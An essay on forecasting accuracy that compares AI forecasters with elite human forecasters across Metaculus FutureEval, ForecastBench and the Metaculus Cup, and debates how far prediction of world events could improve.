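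In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied how well judges did when they overruled an algorithm's recommendations, using decisions made in one American city from October 2016. When they overruled the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it, and most did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to overrule. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

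Researchers can't measure this by counting a judge's mistakes, because they can see whether a defendant turns up for his trial only if she releases him.

Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, and a strict judge jails 20 of them. Of the 80 she releases, 12 miss a court date, which is 15%. We can't tell from this whether she picked the right 20 to jail. But suppose the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and a lenient colleague releases all 100 defendants in a similar group. If 20 of them miss a court date, about 20 of the strict judge's 100 would probably have done so too. Eight of these would have been among the 20 she jailed, a rate of 40%, so she is good at spotting risky defendants. If only 15 of the colleague's defendants miss a court date, the same calculation gives three of the 20 people the strict judge jailed. That is 15%, the same rate as for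 those she released, so she did no better than if she had chosen at random.

Real courts rarely have a judge who releases everyone, so researchers use the records of the more lenient judges to estimate what such a judge would have seen. The results depend on that estimate being right and on the judges having seen similar defendants.

A judge can also do worse than the algorithm while knowing something useful. In the same example, suppose that 25% of the people she jailed would have missed a court date, compared with 15% of those she released. She then has some ability to tell who is riskier, but if the court normally releases people with a 25% risk, jailing them was still a mistake. It would have been better to enter her impression into the algorithm as one more input to be weighted. That wouldn't help the judges whose overrides were no better than random, because they had no useful impression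 to give, or at least didn't act on it.

Judges may also overrule the algorithm for reasons other than risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with others in which they didn't. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright thinks this may be because recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice may fear being blamed if that person commits a crime. If so, some of the judges who did worse than the algorithm may have understood the risk but been protecting themselves from blame.

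Like superforecasters, the successful 10% of judges are a small group who did much better than most people with the same job. A court could identify them by keeping records, and let only them overrule the algorithm. It would have to check that they kept doing well on later cases, because some judges in any large group will look good by luck.

### Machines that can read the file

The formulas in most of these studies used a short list of facts chosen in advance. An AI forecaster built on a language model isn't limited to such a list. If it reads that the professor has broken his leg, it can lower his chance of going to the cinema, even if nobody told it to check for broken legs. It can also read the interview notes and letters of recommendation that earlier researchers had to leave out or turn into numbers.

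This removes the oldest reason for letting people overrule a machine, but only when somebody has written the fact down. A friend who saw the professor fall still has information that a machine lacks if it has no record of the accident. She no longer has an advantage in understanding what the accident means.

A machine that can take any fact into account can also respond to facts that don't matter. It might read a cheerful press release and raise its sales forecast, just as the companies' staff did, or change its estimate because of one vivid story. It can also give different answers to the same question on different days. Its developers can reduce this inconsistency by averaging many runs, but they would have to check its past forecasts to find out whether it mistakes unimportant facts for good reasons to change a forecast.

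The older studies covered patients, students, products and defendants, and there are thousands of each. Experts on wars and elections have fewer cases to learn from and worse feedback, so there is no strong reason to expect them to combine evidence better than doctors. But formulas for wars and elections are also based on fewer cases, and more of the important facts may be known to only a few people.

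The study of Hodgkin's disease is probably the most useful guide to the canvasser's case. The doctors in it were good at recording what they saw but bad at predicting what would follow. If she is like them, she should tell the machine how many former supporters wouldn't open the door, or how many people brought up the local hospital, as well as who she thinks will win.

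## Contests between AI systems and the best human forecasters

AI forecasters that read the news have competed against elite human forecasters since 2024. The humans were clearly ahead at first. By the end of 2026, the main contests pointed to parity on questions that resolve within a few months, meaning that the results were too close to show a statistical difference, though one side may still be better.

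Professional forecasters clearly beat a team of the best AI systems in a live contest from July to September 2024, although some researchers had claimed that year that AI could already match or beat human forecasters.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs a series of contests called FutureEval. Programmers enter AI forecasters, which Metaculus calls bots. Their opponents are ten Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their record on the platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes how the spring 2026 season worked:

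1. The bots, 173 in all, forecast on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.
2. The Pros answered 99 of the same questions, which Metaculus chose largely at random. They had three days for each, and could see and discuss one another's forecasts.
3. The bots had only the last 90 minutes of those three days, and couldn't see what the Pros had said.
4. Metaculus formed a team from the ten bots that scored best on the questions the Pros didn't answer. A bot therefore couldn't get onto the team through luck on the shared questions.
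5. Metaculus combined the forecasts within each team, usually by taking the median, and compared the two teams.

On a yes/no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(b/h),

where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. If the bots say 60%, the Pros say 70%, and the event happens, the bots score −15.4. If it doesn't happen, they score 28.8, because they gave 40% to the right answer and the Pros gave only 30%. Zero means that the teams did equally well.

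These are the bot team's average scores in each season with a comparison:

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

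A score of −20 is roughly what the bots would get if they gave the right answer a 57% chance whenever the Pros gave it 70%. A score of −1.25 is equivalent to giving it about 69%. So after four seasons with no clear improvement, the bots went from far behind the Pros to almost level with them in less than a year.

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), except for the interval, which is a rough calculation from the p value of 0.935. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but its wider interval makes it weaker evidence that the teams are equally good. Wilson found no significant change between the two seasons (p = 0.784).

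The Pros have been ahead in all six seasons. In spring they also did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, although the bots tended to win by larger margins. A team can win most of the questions and still be less accurate. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and one team says 95% while the other says 90%. Nine times in ten the event happens, and the first team gains 5.4 points on the second. One time in ten it doesn't, and the first team loses 69.3 points, so on average it loses by about two points. The Pros may have won more questions in spring only because their forecasts were bolder.

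### Individual Pros and individual bots

People look better when Metaculus ranks everyone individually. In spring, Pros took nine of the top ten places. In summer, they took six of the top ten, including the top four.

But each Pro in this ranking can see the other nine experts' forecasts and comments before settling on her own forecast, while a bot can't see any other entrant's forecasts. The ranking also uses total points, which penalises missed questions. One bot, Preseen-Chestnut, averaged more points per question in spring than six of the ten Pros, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th. Still, four people beat all 274 bots in summer, which is hard to explain if the best bots are already much better forecasters.

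Larger bot teams didn't help. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than a team of the ten best. Averaging reduces noise, but adding weak forecasters also adds their errors, and many of these bots share models and news sources, so they may make the same mistakes.

Better models explain part of the bots' progress. The ten highest-placed outside bot makers who replied to a Metaculus survey all used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a later version. The rest of the progress comes from the harness, the software that tells a model what to search for, runs it several times and combines the results. In earlier seasons, a simple Metaculus bot that ran one standard prompt usually finished in the top ten. In spring 2026, the best such bot came 18th. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that a good harness is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models.

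The maker of GreeneiBot2, the spring winner, says the bot runs several news searches and research tools at once, takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle each question, and combines many forecasts. Most of this is ordinary research done thoroughly, and hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots. People with modest resources could therefore reach roughly the level of the Pros without a new theory of prediction.

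In a February press release, Metaculus (2026) reported projections that AI could overtake its Pro forecasters by mid-2027. The bots haven't done so yet, but they had almost caught up in the season already under way when the release came out, which was sooner than Metaculus expected.

### The Metaculus Cup

In the Metaculus Cup, bots compete directly with members of the public. In summer 2026, bots came first, second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Astral Codex Ten reports that people took the top two places in the spring Cup and Preseen's bot came third.

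Each Cup has about fifty questions over about four months, so luck matters a lot. It also has fewer serious contenders than the number of entrants suggests. According to Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of the platform's own standard bots placed 33rd out of 1,130 people in the spring Cup, but only 54 of those people had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. Among those 54, the bot also placed 33rd, which is below the middle. A bot can be run on every question, and this alone puts it ahead of most entrants.

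Suppose 50 equally skilled people and one better forecaster all forecast on every question. If her advantage equals the typical effect of luck on one person's final score (one standard deviation), she would win only about one Cup in eight. A single win is therefore weak evidence that the winner is the best forecaster.

Three bots in the top five is better evidence of skill than one winning bot. If one serious entrant in ten were a bot, and bots and people were equally skilled, three or more bots would reach the top five less than 1% of the time. But this assumes that the entrants' errors are independent. The bots rely on a few companies' models and read much of the same news, so if one is lucky about a war or an election, several probably are.

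De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares these results to exhibition matches, which seems fair. The Cup shows that AI forecasters can compete at the top. FutureEval gives a better estimate of the gap between AI and human forecasters because it uses chosen teams and more questions. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has more questions than either of the other contests. Each round has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. A computer writes the dataset questions by filling in templates with data such as stock prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. A typical question might be whether a share's price will rise over the next month. The market questions come from forecasting platforms, including Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, and many are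 about one-off events.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from a company called Cassi AI, searches for recent news on several sub-questions, has a group of models make forecasts, and uses another model to combine their reasoning. The difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters had a p value of 0.41, compared with 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

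A p value of 0.14 means that equally accurate forecasters would differ by at least this much about one time in seven. That is too often to conclude that the superforecasters are better, but it doesn't show that they aren't. Cassi's result is closer to what we would expect from equally accurate forecasters, though it would also be likely with a small difference in accuracy.

AI systems did especially well on dataset questions, where 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard. This isn't surprising, because answering 250 such questions requires looking up many base rates. The institute gave more weight to the market questions because they more often require judgement about new events. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on those questions.

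The institute cautioned that it had last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so its comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. The confidence intervals overlapped substantially, and the institute said the results were more consistent with parity than with AI superiority. It added that more results could change the rankings.

### Is the comparison fair?

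Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human scores they are compared with come from a single exercise in July 2024. In that exercise, 39 superforecasters each made their forecasts once, working largely alone. They normally work in teams and update their forecasts as news arrives, and both practices were associated with better accuracy in the Good Judgment Project.

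The old baseline is a problem because the people and the machines have never answered the same questions. ForecastBench tries to correct for this by comparing each forecast on a market question with the market's price. The superforecasters beat the prices of 2024, and Cassi's system beat those of 2026 by slightly more. This comparison favours the superforecasters if prediction markets have become more accurate since 2024, for example because more people trade with the help of AI, and favours Cassi's system if the markets have become less accurate.

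ForecastBench uses the median of the superforecasters' answers, so they already benefit from pooling, which weakens the complaint that they work alone. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite objection, that comparing one model with a crowd of superforecasters is unfair to the model. Discussion can add information that a median can't, but bots also reached parity in FutureEval, which allows discussion.

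Letting forecasters update their forecasts might not favour people. Each AI system also answers each market question only once, and updating is easier for a machine than for a person.

Good Judgment has a stronger case when it complains that a database could largely answer some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Many other market questions are nearly settled before anyone forecasts them. About half have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves forecasters little room to show good judgement.

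Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* also points out that the benchmark has only yes/no questions, while most of the company's clients want a range of possible outcomes. But the little evidence available doesn't suggest that people do better on such questions. In FutureEval's spring season, the bots led by 3.47 points on numeric questions, but trailed by 2.51 on yes/no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice ones. The contest had only 27 numeric questions and nine multiple-choice ones, so these differences may be noise.

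The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results appear to be out yet. The new round would replace the old baseline. De Neufville says that top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. If the institute allows this, the round will compare AI systems with people who use AI rather than with unaided human judgement.

### What copying the market would score

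ForecastBench shows entrants the market price for each market question, so a machine could get a respectable score by repeating that price. Its score would then reflect the knowledge of everyone who has traded, including people like the bettor who saw the jockey looking miserable.

Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. The model therefore added very little to those prices, though this doesn't prove it copied them, since two good forecasters should often agree.

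Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a forum post, works out how well a pure copier would do. For market questions, ForecastBench's published index is

100 × (1 − √(s + C)),

where s is the entrant's average Brier score minus the market's on the same questions, and C is the market's average Brier score over all the market questions. In August 2026, C was 0.0769. The superforecasters had an average score of 0.0830, compared with 0.1003 for the market, so s was −0.0173. Putting this into the formula gives 75.6, which matches their published index.

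These are the figures for August, where higher is better:

| Forecast | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Copy of the market price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Copy of the price shown to entrants, ten days older | 70.9 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, given the price | 68.1 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, not given the price | 51.5 |

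An uninformed guess scores 50, so ForecastBench's own test models could do little more than guess until they saw the market price. Even then, they would have scored better by copying it. This shows how much of a good score can come from the market, though the leading systems may not depend on the price in the same way, because the test models were simple and had no search tools.

Dominus then tested 527 entries individually and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price they were shown. None demonstrably beat it after a correction for running so many tests. Without the correction, if all 527 entries were exactly as good as the market, about 13 would appear to beat it by luck at the usual threshold.

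The headline is misleading because the test used the price on the day forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the price entrants were shown. Some of the 442 entries may have done no worse than the price shown to entrants. Of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 239 scored at or below a copy of the later price, but only 204 scored at or below a copy of the earlier one.

"None beat it" is also weaker than it sounds, because the method could hardly have found a winner. Dominus estimated each p value by resampling an entry's questions 2,000 times, so the smallest p value he could get was 1 in 2,000, or 0.0005. The correction ranks the p values from smallest to largest and requires

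p ≤ 0.05 × k/527

for the entry in place k. A single outstanding entry would need a p value below 0.0001, which 2,000 resamples can't produce. At least six entries would have had to get the smallest possible p value before any of them could pass.

Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) both beat the later price. Dominus thinks omitting it is fair for these two because others had singled them out before the analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which attracted attention because it already topped the same leaderboard. So there is fairly good evidence that superforecasters add something to market prices, and promising but weaker evidence that the best AI system does.

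The formula also shows why scores from different months are hard to compare. In April 2026, Good Judgment reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although nobody had changed a forecast. It fell because harder questions had entered the pool and raised C by about 37%. On April's scale, Cassi's system would have scored about 81.5. A forecast that copied the market price on the due date would have scored 76.3 in April, so the leading AI was slightly worse than the market in April and apparently better in August.

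### Predicting interest rates

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared how well an AI forecaster, the market and superforecasters predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. According to Good Judgment, the newspaper tested the AI on past decisions from November 2024 onwards and took steps to keep later information from it. The AI did about as well as the market. Its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers, and the newspaper concluded that it didn't yet have the judgement to see where the market was wrong.

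Good Judgment says that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market at predicting the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. Before the Fed cut rates at its September 2025 meeting, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's fell below 90% for a time.

This is a small test. The Fed normally makes eight such decisions a year, so there were only about 14 between November 2024 and the newspaper's article. If the market gave a 92% chance of a cut in September 2025, the superforecasters' forecast of 100% beat the market's Brier score for that decision by only 0.0064. They may have understood the Fed better than the market did, or been overconfident and lucky.

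Good Judgment's other example is from 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and futures prices swung to imply that the Fed would stop raising rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. The company argues that an AI anchored to market trackers can't avoid this kind of overreaction, because its forecasts move with the market. That is a good objection to a machine that always follows the market, but a machine could also use past prices to learn when markets tend to overreact.

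### Trading profits

A trader who keeps making money on a prediction market presumably knows something the price doesn't reflect. Several AI companies report such profits. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, a prediction market. It bets when its AI disagrees with the price. One of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, which the newspaper calls the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* identifies him as Theo Summer, a Preseen co-founder.

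The companies reported these results themselves, and they sell forecasts. Luck could also explain the smaller result. If FutureSearch had no skill and had split its money into 100 equal bets at even odds, it would still have gained 6% or more about three times in ten.

Summer's profit is far more striking, since turning $35 into $1.94 million takes almost 16 doublings. Someone who bet everything on each flip of a fair coin would win 16 times in a row only about once in 65,536 attempts. But prediction markets have millions of users. If a million of them tried this, about 15 would succeed, and we would hear about them and not the others. If Summer instead made thousands of small bets and won steadily, his profit would be strong evidence of skill. His full trading record would show which explanation is closer to the truth.

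Even a skilled trader isn't necessarily a better forecaster than a superforecaster. He may profit by reacting to news a few minutes sooner, or by looking for markets where most other traders are careless. Summer also used AI as a tool, so his profit may show what a person and a machine can do together.

### Questions these contests leave out

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that general-purpose chatbots are only about six months behind specialised systems. Four Pros were at the top of FutureEval's summer ranking, so it is doubtful that AI forecasters beat the best people, but the evidence from all three contests fits the claim that they equal them.

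AI's performance on other kinds of question is less clear. Decision-makers often need answers to conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, such as how likely a recession is if a government raises taxes. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute told Astral Codex Ten that they thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions.

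The contests also provide little evidence about people with inside knowledge, because the Pros and superforecasters are mostly generalists who work from public sources. Reuters' *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap* (2026) gives a small example from fantasy football, in which people choose teams of real footballers. In the first eight weeks of the season, seven teams that followed chatbots' instructions averaged 499 points, compared with 502 for the average human player and about 575 for the top 1,000. A former champion told Reuters that people are better at judging whether a footballer will play, which depends on injuries and managers' choices. That may be true, but the top 1,000 have also been very lucky if they are simply this season's leaders among millions of players.

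A contest between people and machines can't reveal mistakes that both make. Astral Codex Ten says that the best human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress year after year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved math problems, by the end of the year. If both sides say 5% and the event happens, FutureEval's head-to-head score is zero, the same as if both had said 95%. Equal performance therefore doesn't show whether both sides are close to the limit of what anyone could predict or far from it.

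## Estimates of how much more could be predicted

Evidence about how much more could be predicted has to come from outside forecasting contests. Narayanan and Kapoor think there is little room for improvement, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say that AI can far outperform people at only a few tasks, such as chess, where human limitations are severe.

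They argue that faster calculation would help a forecaster little, although a chess player gains a lot from calculating millions of moves. They think a trained team with fairly simple software can already get almost everything useful out of the evidence. They didn't measure the irreducible error.

### What the prediction now says

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, kept the prediction but explained it differently. They wrote that the irreducible error can change over time. Better polls reduce it, and so does training that helps people use them, some of which may come from research done with AI. This agrees with the definition used here, in which the error depends on the information a forecaster could obtain. Forecasts could therefore become much more accurate without refuting their prediction, as long as people with the same data remained about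 as accurate as the machines.

They don't appear to have revised the prediction since. In a July 2026 keynote, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan argues that their wider framework is correct unless there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, objected that evolution never selected people for their Brier scores, so it would be a strange coincidence if they had reached the limit of forecasting accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability comes from tools and training more than from biology. That is a fair answer to the point about evolution, but it doesn't show that people with good tools are near the limit.

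The revised version is harder to test, because the people may use AI. Suppose a machine has an expected Brier score of 0.08 on some questions and unaided professionals have 0.12. A professional who copies the machine's forecasts will also score 0.08, so the machine can't outperform her. The original essay mentioned only "simple automated tools", which presumably excludes copying a superintelligence, but the guide says that advances in AI could improve both the machine's forecasts and the people's.

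Critics have chosen a stricter comparison. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja gives a 60% chance that AI will meaningfully outperform most trained people working without AI by the end of November 2026. *ai is not normal technology*, a critique from May 2026, counts Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction among those that events have falsified or soon will. That goes too far on the present evidence, because the main contests point to parity, which their prediction allows. We would also see parity for a while if AI were on its way to surpassing people.

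### Markets against a very simple formula

The best-known evidence for a low ceiling on prediction comes from sport and films. In *Prediction Without Markets*, Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) compared betting markets with polls and simple formulas on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and about 100 films. Markets should be hard to beat, because anyone who knows something the price doesn't reflect can make money by trading on it.

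One of their formulas for football used only home advantage and the two teams' recent results. Home teams win 58% of games, so it gave the home team a chance of

0.58 + (R_home − R_away)/2,

where each R is the share of its last 16 games that a team had won. If the home team had won 12 and the visitors eight, this gives 0.58 + (0.75 − 0.5)/2, or about 70%. The formula leaves out injuries, the weather, and everything else that fans argue about.

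The researchers also converted each method's forecasts into predictions of the points difference at the end of the game, and measured accuracy by the root mean squared error. The market's error was 13.3 points. The formula's error was only 0.4 points (3%) larger, and that of a poll of football enthusiasts was 1% larger. Predicting from home advantage alone, without considering which teams were playing, gave an error of 14.5 points.

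Even a badly designed poll did fairly well. Goel and colleagues paid online workers three cents per prediction, with no penalty for being wrong, and averaged the answers of those who said they were confident. On the chance of a home win, this poll had an error of 0.47, compared with 0.46 for the market. To check whether the market was consistently wrong about particular teams, they also fitted a model that could correct its prediction for each team, but the error was still 13.3 points.

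In the study, several quite different methods predicted games about equally well from public information, which suggests that a cleverer method using the same information wouldn't do much better. The study concludes that there may be "rather severe limits to prediction". But none of the polls or formulas used players' medical scans or recordings of training sessions, so the results don't show how much a machine with that information could have predicted.

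Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, now applies its lesson to AI in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*. He argues that most of the things we want to predict are chaotic and about as hard to forecast as next month's weather. He expects AI forecasters to become only slightly better than the best people.

Reeves doesn't think this low ceiling makes AI any less powerful. He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill, so we would learn nothing about a machine from its failure to beat people. In a footnote, he limits his claim to the next couple of years and says that "maybe all bets are off for an actual superintelligence".

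### Children's lives and Twitter cascades

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for children at age 15, including their school grades and whether their family had been evicted. The data came from a long-running study of American children born around 2000. It included almost 13,000 variables for about 4,200 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams hadn't seen.

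They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for. Predicting the average for every family scores 0, and predicting every outcome exactly scores 1. The best R² was about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average, since √0.8 is about 0.89. A simple regression with four variables did almost as well as the best teams.

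The teams used many different methods, but their predictions resembled one another more than they resembled what happened, so choosing a different existing method probably wouldn't have helped much. The data are a more likely obstacle. The survey had three times as many variables as families, which makes it hard for any method to learn which combinations of variables matter, and the teams had no information about the six years after the child turned nine. A teacher who had seen last term's report could presumably have predicted a 15-year-old's grades much better than any team did. The challenge therefore found a limit to what people could learn from that survey, but it is only weak evidence that teenagers' lives are random.

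Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to separate the two explanations by studying cascades on Twitter, in which people pass a post on to their followers, who may pass it on again. Their model divides prediction error into a part due to inadequate data or methods and a part due to the system itself.

To see how this works, imagine releasing exactly the same post many times. Its audience will vary, because a popular user may or may not be looking at her phone. No forecast made beforehand can predict that variation from the content of the post or the popularity of its author. The highest possible R² is therefore

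1 − (variance among identical posts)/(variance among all posts).

If the first variance is 40 and the second is 100, even a perfect forecaster can't get above 0.6.

Martin and colleagues' best models accounted for less than half the variation in how widely real posts were shared. Because nobody can repeat a real post under identical conditions, they then simulated posts spreading through an artificial network similar to Twitter. They found that even slight uncertainty about a post's quality made its audience much harder to predict. They concluded that a realistic limit on accuracy was close to what they had already achieved, and probably lower for social systems where data are harder to get.

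Of these studies, this one comes closest to finding a limit on prediction that lies in the world itself. But its ceiling depends on how well a simulation matches real people, and it applies only to forecasts made before a post starts to spread. Someone who can watch the first hour of sharing has much better information. Political forecasters are often in that position, because they can follow an election through months of polls.

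### Is geopolitics like sport?

Alexander answered Reeves in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). He sees about a 70% chance that AI will far outperform the best human forecasters.

He points out that 3% can be a lot. Using the two teams' records reduced the error in football predictions by 0.8 points, from 14.5 to 13.7, and the market's extra information reduced it by another 0.4, half as much as the records did. (He calls these percentage points, but they are points in the final score.) For films, the markets beat a simple model by about 6%. That model already used the number of cinemas that would show the film and how often people were searching for it on Google, which is enough to distinguish a blockbuster from an obscure independent film.

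More importantly, he argues that sport is unusually hard to predict because people want it to be. Leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched, since few fans would pay to watch a contest with a known winner. Nobody does this for geopolitics, where a forecaster can say with 99% confidence, for example, that the United States won't bomb Canada next month.

Goel and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection and looked separately at games between a team that had won at least nine of its past 16 games and one that had lost at least nine. In these more lopsided games, the markets' errors were 13.0 and 13.2 points and the formula's was 13.5, so the markets still had only a small lead. Alexander isn't convinced, because people improve on 50% guesses by much more when they forecast world events. In the football data, the markets' Brier score was about 0.04 better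 than always saying 50%. On Metaculus, professional forecasters scored about 0.13 better, so they have already removed about three times as much error as the sports figures suggest is possible.

This is a good reason not to apply the sports ceiling directly to world events. But the gap of 0.13 doesn't show that forecasts could be better than the professionals', because easy questions can produce a large gap even when no better forecast is possible. Suppose that 80 of 100 questions are about events with a 1% chance, and the other 20 are about coin tosses. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Someone who gives the right probability for every question expects to score about 0.058, which is 0.19 better, and nobody can expect to do better than that.

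It would be better to compare the professionals with a simple model of geopolitics, like the football formula, based on how often governments fall or ceasefires hold. If the model's scores came close to the professionals', Reeves's view would look stronger. If they were much worse, we would know that judgement adds more in politics than in sport, but not how much more a machine could add.

Alexander also suggests that some questions may be the opposite of a football game, such as whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. He thinks someone who fully understood both AI and economics could know almost everything relevant to the answer. That seems optimistic, because the answer may also depend on laws nobody has drafted, a war over chip factories, and discoveries nobody has made. But he is right that the ceiling on predictability differs from one question to another, so a single figure for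 "geopolitics" hides a lot of variation.

### Three guesses at the ceiling

Alexander then tries to put a number on the ceiling. He uses a forecasting scale based on Metaculus results, on which always saying 50% scores about −20, GPT-4 and the average person score about 0, the best AI forecasters score 30, and professional forecasters score 35. He puts the world's best team at 40 to 50. A perfect score happens to be about 100. He assumes in turn that AI's eventual lead over the best people will be as large as three other leads:

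| Assumed size of AI's lead over the best people | Ceiling | Average forecast for an event that will happen, if the market says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets' lead over simple models | 56 | 54% |
| The best team's lead over other professionals | 65 | 56% |
| Chess programs' lead over human champions | 85 | 62% |

The team in the second comparison is Samotsvety, a group of highly successful forecasters, and its score affects the estimate more than anything else in the calculation. Its published record suggests a score of 50, which is 15 above the professionals, and adding another 15 gives a ceiling of 65. But Alexander notes that the record is partly an advertisement, and one of his reviewers thought 40 was more realistic. A score of 40 would reduce the team's lead to five points and the ceiling to 45.

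The chess comparison relies on the same number. Alexander says the best programs can now give a top human player a head start of 2.4 pawns, which he rounds up to three. That is about three times the difference between a world champion and an average grandmaster, so he adds three times Samotsvety's lead over the professionals. A lead of 15 should give 95, so he presumably used a smaller lead to get 85. If Samotsvety scores 40, the same method gives 55.

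Chess also differs from forecasting in that both players can see the whole board and nothing happens by chance. Only the opponent's choices could surprise a perfect player, and better thinking could in principle remove every mistake. Some of Alexander's readers objected that a chess program can practise against itself millions of times. He replied that this affects how easily a machine could reach the ceiling on performance, but not where the ceiling is. That is correct, but it doesn't address the fact that a forecaster's ceiling depends on hidden and future facts.

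The comparison with markets is the most cautious of the three and the closest to the subject, but even it doesn't measure the limit of what can be predicted. It measures the size of one past improvement, from which we can guess that another of the same size might follow.

Alexander acknowledges that much of the arithmetic is guesswork, that he relied on AI for some of it, and that the scale is logarithmic, which may distort the differences he wants to measure. He adds that the true gain could be "some totally different amount" if AI doesn't resemble earlier technologies. His numbers help show what moderate improvement would look like, but they shouldn't change anyone's mind about whether it will happen.

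### Why 54% is better than it sounds

Moving an even market to 54% for an event that will happen is a bigger improvement than it sounds, because 54% is an average over many events and the individual forecasts would have to be much further from 50%.

Suppose the market says 50% for each of 100 events, and half of them happen. The machine gives 64% to half of the events and 36% to the rest, and it is perfectly calibrated, so 32 of the first 50 happen and 18 of the second 50 do. The average probability it gave to the 50 events that happened is

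(32 × 0.64 + 18 × 0.36)/50 = 0.54.

A machine at the lowest of the three ceilings might typically adjust the market's forecast by 14 percentage points, in the right direction 64% of the time. At the highest ceiling, it would adjust the forecast by about 24 points, in the right direction about 74% of the time. If it bet at the market's price, it would make money very quickly.

The effect on accuracy is smaller. On these evenly balanced questions, the market's Brier score is 0.25. The machine's expected score would be about 0.23 with Alexander's lowest ceiling, 0.22 with the middle one, and 0.19 with the highest. Most of the error would remain in every case. AI could therefore forecast far better than people even if most events stay unpredictable.

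Alexander's estimates also affect how soon we could tell who is right. In his earlier Astral Codex Ten post, he reported that AI scores were rising by 0.9 points a month and said we should have a decisive answer within two years. Starting from a score of 30, two years at that rate would take AI to about 52. That would be clearly better than professional forecasters, and enough to refute Narayanan and Kapoor if the improvement mattered in practice. But it would still be below the lowest of the three ceilings, so it wouldn't show where progress will stop.

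### Weather, where researchers have measured the limit

Unlike forecasters in other fields, weather forecasters can estimate how far ahead anyone could predict. They run a detailed computer model of the atmosphere twice, from slightly different starting conditions, and track how the two runs diverge. Once the runs are no more alike than the weather on two randomly chosen days at the same time of year, the forecast is useless. Since the 1960s, such studies have usually put the limit for day-by-day forecasts at about two weeks.

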